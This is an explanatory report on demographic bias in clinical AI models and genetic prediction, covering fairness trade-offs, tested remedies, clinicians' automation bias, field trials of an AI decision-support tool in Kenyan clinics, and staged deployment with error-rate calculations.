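Models trained on genetic data can be much less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the training data. The best-measured example is the polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate a trait or the risk of a disease. *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) tested scores built from European data for 17 traits. The scores were about 1.6 times less accurate in South Asians than in Europeans, 2 times less accurate in East Asians and 4.5 times less accurate in Africans.

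One reason is that many of the variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the trait, and this link can be weaker in another population. The training data may also lack variants that are common elsewhere. About 79% of participants in the underlying genetic studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population.

Broad ancestry labels can hide some differences in accuracy. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that polygenic scores were steadily less accurate the further people were genetically from the training population. Even among people classed as European, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy against genetic distance as well as comparing labelled groups.

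Models that use a person's DNA to predict how active a gene is have a similar problem. Keys and colleagues (2020) found that widely used models, trained mostly on people of European descent, performed poorly in African Americans. Newer DNA and protein language models learn largely from reference genomes and sequences from many species, so they may have different gaps and need their own tests.

### Two definitions of equal accuracy

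A model has equal error rates if its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in every group. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without it whom the model flags. A model has equal predictive value if a positive result is equally likely to be right in every group. If the disease is more common in one group, a model usually cannot meet both criteria, even though each seems like basic fairness.

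Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A (20% have the disease) | Group B (5% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 67% | 30% |

The error rates are equal, but a positive result is right twice as often in group A. To reach 67% in group B while still finding 40 of the 50 patients, the model could wrongly flag only 20 of the 950 healthy people, a false-positive rate of about 2%, so the error rates would differ between the groups. Kleinberg, Chouldechova and their colleagues showed in work published in 2016 and 2017 that this conflict is general. A useful model can have equal error rates and equal predictive values only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the model raises no false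 alarms.

The hospital therefore has to decide which inequality would do more harm. If the main danger is a missed cancer, it should prioritize equal sensitivity. If a positive result leads to a risky biopsy, predictive value matters more, because 70% of the positive results in group B would expose a healthy person to that risk.

### When group membership should change an answer

A change in the answer is a fault only if the patient's demographic group should not affect the decision. Sex determines who can have prostate cancer, and age affects the risk of most diseases.

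Race can also affect the recommended treatment for the woman with heart failure. If she identifies as Black, her heart pumps weakly, and she still has severe symptoms on standard treatment, US guidelines recommend adding hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate. The main trial of this combination enrolled only Black patients. A model that suggests these drugs only for the Black version of her summary is following the guideline, but the guideline doesn't justify referring only one version of the patient to a specialist.

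Race and ancestry are often rough substitutes for something doctors can measure directly. A gene variant found mainly in people of Asian ancestry greatly increases the risk of a severe skin reaction to the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. Ancestry is a good reason to test for the variant before prescribing the drug, but once the doctor has the result, ancestry should no longer affect this decision. Similarly, for the children in Wang and colleagues' experiment, national obesity rates become much less useful once a doctor knows a child's weight, diet and family history.

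Medical opinion about these adjustments also changes. Until 2021, the standard US equation raised estimated kidney function by about 16% for Black patients. This turned a result of 52 into 60, which could make kidney disease look milder. Specialist societies now recommend an equation without race. A tester who used an old textbook as the answer key would mark an answer that follows current advice as wrong.

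Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance which differences are clinically defensible for each pair of attribute and task, and exclude those pairs from any claim of bias. As with changes in wording, clinicians should make these judgements before they see the model's answers.

### Where the differences come from

Training text is one likely source of these differences. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, made the patient Black 97% of the time. The disease is more common in Black Americans, but not to that extent. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 generated cases of 18 conditions with US disease statistics. Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44% in o3-mini's cases and 31% in DeepSeek-R1's. Textbooks and teaching cases that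 often pair a disease with one group could produce this pattern, though neither study traced it to particular texts.

Models trained on medical records can also learn to reproduce unequal care. In an emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women received an opioid, compared with 56% of the men. A model trained to predict what doctors prescribed would learn to recommend opioids less often for women. It would also score well on a test that counted those prescriptions as correct.

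The best-documented case involves software that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

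Medical measurements can be less accurate for some groups. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) examined patients whose fingertip oxygen readings looked acceptable, at 92% to 96%. Blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. A model that receives only the fingertip reading cannot identify the patients in danger. If the tester also uses that reading as the correct answer, the gap will not appear in the results.

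Missing data can have the same effect. Manrai and colleagues (2016) found that laboratories had wrongly told several patients of African ancestry that harmless genetic variants they carried caused a serious heart-muscle disease. These variants were common among Black Americans, but the studies that first linked them to the disease had included few or no Black people in their comparison groups. According to the paper's simulations, including even a small number of Black Americans in those groups would probably have prevented the mistake.

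## Reducing differences between demographic groups

A hospital that finds a difference between groups can change the model's instructions, the patient's record, the training data, the threshold for action or the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried most of these changes on medical tasks, usually with models that developers have since replaced. None of these changes corrects a faulty measurement. If a fingertip sensor overestimates a Black patient's blood oxygen, the model needs a blood test result to give better advice.

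### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

Suppose a triage model misses 10% of urgent cases in group A and 20% in group B. The table shows what different remedies might do.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Levelling down | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Narrow fix, on the wording used in testing | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Narrow fix, on new wording | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
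| Real improvement, on either wording | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

Levelling down closes the gap by making care worse for the better-served group. With 1,000 urgent patients in each group, it would miss 100 more people in group A and help nobody in group B, yet it has the smallest gap in the table. The narrow fix gives the same results as the real improvement until someone rewords the cases.

### Telling the model to ignore the patient's group

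An instruction to ignore demographic details is easy to add to a prompt, but it is unreliable. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* used one in a test of children's emergency triage. The researchers told the models to consider only the child's clinical condition and to ignore other details, including race, language, insurance and housing. When they added one phrase about the child's background or visit, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still changed the urgency level 16% of the time. When they added that the family needed an interpreter, the model rated 17% of children more urgent and 9% less urgent. When they added that the family spoke English, it rated 5% more urgent and 14% less urgent. The researchers did not run the cases without the instruction, so it may have prevented some changes.

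*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) tested models on difficult cases from *JAMA*, each written in male, female and gender-neutral versions. An instruction to avoid bias lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 points for men, 3.9 for women and 3.0 for the neutral versions, which left the gap between men and women almost unchanged. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 1.7 points higher for men and 0.5 points lower for women than with the original prompt.

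*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* presents step-by-step reasoning more favorably. The number of significant race and sex differences varied with the prompting method, while accuracy did not differ significantly. But the study found few such differences, so the variation could easily be due to chance.

Jia and colleagues greatly reduced measured bias by telling models to be fair and impartial. DeepSeek-V3's score for associating Black patients with unfavourable words fell from 0.945 to 0.048. However, they tested the instruction only on word associations, which are a poor guide to clinical decisions. They also had GPT-4o review DeepSeek-V3's word choices, which cut the average score by 0.474. The model's average in the main experiment was 0.47, so a cut of this size would bring it to about zero. Since some categories remained biased,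 others may have fallen below zero, favouring the opposite group.

### Deleting demographic details

A hospital can remove a patient's race or sex from the text before the model reads it, but the model can often infer them from other details. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), Google's Gemma-2-9B inferred race from people's names with 88% to 95% accuracy, depending on the format of the question. In the United States, a patient's neighbourhood and type of insurance give further clues, and clinical notes also contain clues. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Adam and colleagues in which models could still identify patients' race after explicit mentions were removed.

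French adjectives and participles often have masculine and feminine forms, which can reveal a patient's sex even after "Madame" is deleted. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) compared several versions of 100 French patient texts, including the full text and a bare list of social facts. Bias scores fell significantly only when the researchers removed the grammatical gender markers.

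Writing style is harder to remove. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold whole cases in patients' own voices, without stating race or income, and clinical models were less accurate on the retold versions. Software could rewrite each message in a neutral style first, but it might lose a detail or a sign of hesitation that matters.

Deletion can also remove information that a patient's care depends on. Wang and colleagues point out that weight thresholds for Asian people differ from Western norms. For adults with another risk factor, for example, US guidelines advise considering diabetes screening from a body mass index of 25, or 23 for Asian Americans. Without the patient's ancestry, a model could wrongly dismiss a reading of 24. A triage model rarely needs to know that a patient is homeless, but a model that plans the same patient's discharge does, because the patient may have nowhere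 to refrigerate insulin. The hospital should therefore decide separately for each task what to delete.

### Training on paired or balanced cases

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti trained medical models to answer the same way whether or not a question mentions the patient's group (*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024)). Their method has four steps:

1. A stronger model, Gemini, answers a medical question that does not mention race or gender.
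2. Software adds a randomly chosen group to the question.
3. The model in training answers the altered question twice.
4. Training favours whichever answer is closer in meaning to Gemini's.

Before training, the probabilities given by the medical model OpenBioLLM differed between groups by more than 15 points on 6 of 10 questions about ordering scans, and by as much as 35 points. Training on about 1,500 questions reduced the largest differences on scans and referrals for every model, and differences also shrank in the pain and triage cases. Accuracy on 500 general research questions did not fall much.

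These results do not rule out levelling down, in which the gap between groups narrows because some groups are treated worse. Every patient in the pain cases should get treatment, so every refusal is an error. But Poulain and colleagues score models by the largest difference in refusal probability between groups, and a model that refused all groups equally often would get a perfect score.

Ordinary training on the task may also help. The triage researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 model-written cases with urgency levels that nurses had assigned, plus 245 cases that experts had prepared. The share of changed answers fell from 16% to 5%. Part of that fall is greater steadiness when any phrase is added, so the table compares opposite phrases. Each gap is the difference in net urgency, the share of children rated more urgent minus the share rated less urgent:

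| Phrases compared | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an interpreter, speaks English | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Unstable housing, stable housing | 30.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Black, white | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the language gap and greatly reduced the housing gap. Race had made almost no difference to begin with. After fine-tuning, the model raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, up from 86% of cases before, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text.

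The researchers also report stable answers on an external set of 245 handbook-style cases. However, they describe the experts' training cases in the same words and report the same number of them, so the model may have trained on these test cases. Nurses' decisions are also an uncertain standard, since the triage study cites evidence that nurses assign urgency unequally by race and language.

Benkirane and colleagues had mixed results when they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 cases balanced by gender and ethnicity. The accuracy gap between women and men fell from 1.6 to 1.0 points, but the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 6.0 to 7.9 points. Accuracy for Black patients went from 2.5 points above that for patients of unstated ethnicity to 2.4 points below. The reported accuracies differ in steps of about half a point, which suggests roughly 200 cases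 per group, so a 5-point change would be only about ten cases.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) argues that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough, because 65.6% of the model's significant associations contradicted the frequencies in the hospital notes. ClinicalBERT could have learned those associations from the general text it was trained on before the notes. Rebalancing is more promising where the data lacks a group, as with the misread heart-muscle variants.

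*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose experiment at Meta, found that standard training for helpfulness widened differences between groups. One cause was the reward model, the program that grades answers during training, which gave identical answers higher marks when the prompt described a white or male person. The researchers then trained the model to predict similar next words whichever group the prompt described. This worked well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests, but in open-ended answers the model still inserted remarks about the person's group. A method that compared the quality of whole answers did better, but no method restored the even treatment the model had shown before helpfulness training.

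### Current guidelines and the kidney equation

If a model has learned an outdated rule, software can retrieve the current guideline and add it to the prompt. Kidney function is a good test case, because the standard US equation dropped its upward adjustment for Black patients in 2021. Laboratories estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood (the eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The adjustment, a factor of 1.159 in the 2009 equation, was there because Black participants in the underlying studies had faster filtration on average at the same creatinine level. The 2021 equation is

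eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

where S is creatinine in mg/dL, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Suppose the 68-year-old woman with heart failure has a creatinine of 1.2. The 2009 equation gives 54 because she is Black, and would give 46 if she were not. The 2021 equation gives 49 either way.

Critics of the old adjustment argued that race is a social category and a poor substitute for biology, and that a higher estimate could delay a Black patient's referral or placement on the transplant list. Its defenders replied that dropping race would make the estimates less accurate, and that too low an estimate can lead doctors to withhold a drug or underdose it.

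Inker and colleagues compared the equations with directly measured filtration in 2021, and their results support parts of both arguments. The old equation overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Removing only the multiplier produced an underestimate of 7.1 in Black participants. The refitted equation underestimates by 3.6 in Black people and overestimates by 3.9 in everyone else. The errors are now about equal in size, largely because they grew for people who are not Black. Black patients may see a specialist sooner, however, because their filtration is now underestimated rather than overestimated. Equations that add a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and had smaller differences between groups, so measuring it is the most attractive remedy where the test is available.

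Language models have repeated the old race-based rule for eGFR. Young and Matthews describe a 2023 experiment in which Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based misconceptions, including one on eGFR, five times each. Every model gave some debunked answers, and the answers varied between runs. The result may not hold for the models of late 2026. A hospital can check its own model by asking for this woman's eGFR with and without her race. Answers of 49 both times match the current equation, while 54 with her race and 46 without it match the old one.

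Retrieval should correct this error if the document collection contains the 2021 equation but not the 2009 one. An ordinary calculator should do the arithmetic. Benkirane, Poulain and their colleagues did not test retrieval as a remedy for bias, so the argument for using it is based on how it works. Retrieval cannot help where the guideline itself is unfair or does not cover the decision.

### Separate decision thresholds

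When a model produces a risk score, a hospital can use a different cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro described this approach in 2016 for conventional prediction models. Suppose each group has 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, and a cut-off of 50 finds 80 of the sick patients in group A but only 65 in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 40 might find 80 there too, but increase the group's false alarms from 90 to 150. The hospital could instead level down by raising group A's cut-off until it also found only 65 sick patients.

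This method requires knowing the patient's group at decision time, and a cut-off that depends on race may break discrimination law. Cut-offs for small groups are also uncertain. A chatbot that writes advice has no cut-off to adjust, so the method suits EHR foundation models better.

### Altering features inside the model

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for representations of race in two sizes of Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into more readable features. Although only 4.3% of the discharge summaries mentioned race, a single feature separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

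Ahsan and Wallace then turned this feature up while each model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations gave race as a reason. These increases do not measure how the models treat Black patients in normal use. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how many "yes" answers resulted, and because the feature responds to gunshot wounds, it may suggest violence directly.

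Switching the feature off worked well when the models did the simple task of inventing patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

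The benefit almost disappeared on realistic tasks. The models judged from real hospital notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether to give pain relief in the Q-Pain cases. The largest racial gap was for fibroids, where stating that the patient was Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.51, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 62%. Switching off nine race features reduced that gap by only 0.05, which would lower the 62% only to 61%. It had no effect in three of the five tests. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to judge white patients to be at risk.

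The earlier study by Ahsan and colleagues suggests why. In another open model, OLMo-7B, they copied the internal activity for "Male" into one layer and amplified it. Every patient the model then invented with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis was a man. Information about race was spread over several layers, and the same method had only a partial effect on it. If a model stores race together with clinical concepts, removing all information about race would also remove medical information.

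### What a fair comparison would report

Researchers comparing remedies should test each one on the same model and cases, and report missed cases and false alarms for every group before and after applying it. They should then repeat the test with new wording and open-ended answers, include paraphrases as a control, and confirm that changes to the medical facts still alter the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also recommends checking explanations, because they can contain stereotypes even when the answer stays the same. Existing studies take only some of these steps.

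| Study | Accuracy for each group | Test beyond the original task or cases | Check that medical facts still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage study | No | Yes, but the cases may overlap with training | Yes |
| Benkirane and colleagues | Yes | Explanations as well as answers | No |
| Poulain and colleagues | No, only overall | Yes, three kinds of task | No |
| Ahsan and Wallace | No | Yes, simple and realistic tasks | No |
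| Jia and colleagues | No | No, word associations only | No |

Accuracy for each group is the hardest item to add because measuring it takes many cases. If a model misses 10% of urgent cases in one group and 20% in another, a hospital needs about 1,070 urgent cases from each group to measure the gap to within 3 percentage points. The triage study used 352 cases, and Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tasks had between 100 and 437. Tests with paired cases need fewer cases, but they cannot show whether a remedy helps the model find more of the real patients it previously missed.

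## Releasing a model under clinician review and monitoring it in use

Every remedy so far leaves some faults, and hospitals mostly rely on a clinician to catch them before they reach a patient. When researchers tested this safeguard by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, many followed it, including physicians who had just completed a course on judging a model's output.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

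People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. This automation bias predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better than beginners, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

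*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of diagnostic advice from a language model. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

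The second group's top diagnosis was correct 14 percentage points less often. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, that group did about 29 points worse on them. The trial had no group working without a model, so part of the gap may come from the model helping the first group rather than harming the second.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) first measured how clinicians performed without AI. They then showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states cases of possible pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease with predictions from an image model, some of which came from a deliberately biased version.

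| Experiment | No model | Ordinary or correct advice | Wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least experienced readers | Not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, most experienced readers | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | Not measured | 90.5% | 76.1% (three of six cases wrong) |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanation | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
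| Jabbour and colleagues, with explanation | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |

Planted errors can be more frequent or more obvious than real ones. Chanda and colleagues instead used their dermatology system's own mistakes. Their 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time without the system and 82.6% with it. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64% of cases where they were wrong and the system was right, but gave up the right answer in 35% of cases where they were right and the system was wrong.

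With those two rates, a tool can mislead clinicians often and still help on average. Suppose physicians are right 70% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, physicians who see the model's advice correct about 164 wrong answers and change 37 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 127. If the model is right only 60% of the time for a smaller group of patients, physicians correct 116 answers in 1,000 of their cases and get 99 wrong that they had right, a net gain of 17. Clinician review therefore doesn't remove differences in a model's performance between groups. Both groups benefit in this example, but the gap in accuracy between them grows by 11 percentage points.

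### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the explanations marked the parts of the image that the model had used. For the biased version of the model, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who understood the markings had good reason to reject these predictions, yet explanations reduced the loss of accuracy only from 11.3 to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* cites a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%.

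Written reasoning looks more promising in one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy | Share of wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
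| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. The case against the list of five diagnoses is clearer. A list can look complete, and a radiologist may stop looking for a sixth possibility.

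Citations seem to make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one. Wrong answers that attract a supporting citation may also be more plausible, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. A hospital that shows sources should therefore also test whether clinicians open them.

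Another option is to have the clinician record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which both orders, model first and clinician first, gave better results than conventional resources. Recording the clinician's diagnosis first also helps with monitoring, because the hospital can see which decisions the model changed.

### Clinicians and models together

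Clinicians using a model can do worse than the model alone. The best-known example is the 2024 trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use GPT-4 or only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

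Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the evidence published up to June 2025. Only ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, and most of the pooled results rest on two or three of them:

- Diagnostic accuracy was 1.59 times as high with a model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost anything.
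- Combined scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1). The range expected in a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.
- Clinicians took about as long with a model as without one.
- Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

Only the second result is significant, and its range for new settings is wide, so a hospital cannot assume it will see the same benefit. It needs evidence from its own clinicians, or at least from clinicians doing similar work with real patients.

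### Evidence from Penda Health's clinics

The largest body of such evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. When a clinician moves from one part of the record to the next, a tool called AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o. The tool shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for moderate concerns. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before carrying on.

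*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes of 5,666 visits. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 49%, compared with 57%).

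Even with the tool, reviewers found a treatment error in about half of visits, although they agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error. They also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green, so a green rating gave little assurance that the treatment was correct.

A more serious weakness is that the reviewers saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design at two Nigerian clinics. On-site physicians examined the same patients and judged assisted and unassisted plans without knowing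 which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patient outcomes as its main measure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.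 A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

Clinicians' response to red alerts may be part of the reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought their response was justified in 28%. The main problem was that clinicians did not fully follow good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

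The results differed for an earlier version, which clinicians had to click a button to consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by mostly the same team, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final notes. It completely removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, only slightly more than the number with harmful recommendations.

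These studies say little about the four properties:

- On equal treatment, the trial found no sign that the tool's effect varied with patients' age or sex, but it was too small to exclude modest differences, and neither study compared the tool's own errors between groups.
- On robustness, neither study reworded notes to see whether the alerts changed. One clinician did complain that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".
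- On explanations, each alert came with a reason, but nobody tested whether the reason had produced the alert.
- On privacy, Penda removed identifiers before sharing records for research, and found possible ones in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Neither study tried to extract patient data from the system.

### Confirmed harm and alleged harm

To attribute an injury to a model, an investigator must show that the patient was harmed, that the model's output was wrong or missing, and that the output contributed to the harm. Most reports show only one or two of these.

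Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during Korom and colleagues' study, five in the group without the AI tool and seven in the group with it. Each group had one death. An infant in the AI group had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool issued several red alerts that correctly recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because at that point the alerts did not always appear on the screen.

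The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by a clinician without the tool. The software was running in the background for comparison and produced red alerts that nobody could see. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three cases, however, it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a woman received an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. These reports depend on staff noticing a problem, so they may miss harm that looks like the normal course of an illness.

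Older diagnostic software has caused confirmed harm. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Conversations with consumer chatbots are often unavailable for review. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man hospitalized for bromide poisoning who said he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Tests confirmed the poisoning, but his doctors never saw the chat, so his account is the only evidence of ChatGPT's role.

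Reports of benefit should be read with the same caution. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child with a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but only the clinician's own judgement supports the claim that she would otherwise have missed it.

### Releasing a model in stages

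For high-risk uses, Patil and colleagues recommend starting with a silent test, in which the model runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The death of the young adult at Penda is a reason to decide beforehand who will read the most urgent alerts during the test.

After that, a hospital can loosen its checks step by step, as in a pilot that Utah approved in 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can now write initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

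Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no errors are found in 100 patients, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, which would mean up to 300 errors in a service with 10,000 patients. If none are found in 500, the limit is 0.6%, or up to 60 errors in the same service. A single error among the first 100 patients raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%.

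The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error, which the trials above make doubtful. If the physician catches only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A hospital can estimate the share of errors its physicians catch by adding known errors to the review queue, with software that stops them from reaching patients. It can also have some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

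The definition of an error matters as much as the number of cases the hospital reviews. In an early audit of AI Consult, Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases, 99 of which had enough detail to judge, and found no unsafe advice. The later review of the same generation of the tool found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases is about 1 in 3,000. The tool may have changed between the reviews, but the two sets of reviewers probably also had different standards.

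The later stages in Utah also protect patients less directly, because after the 100th patient a physician finds a mistake only once the patient has the prescription. This is acceptable for most acne creams, but some topical retinoids are unsuitable in pregnancy. A hospital adapting this schedule for a riskier drug should keep requiring approval before treatment well past the 100th patient, or permanently for patients who could be badly harmed.

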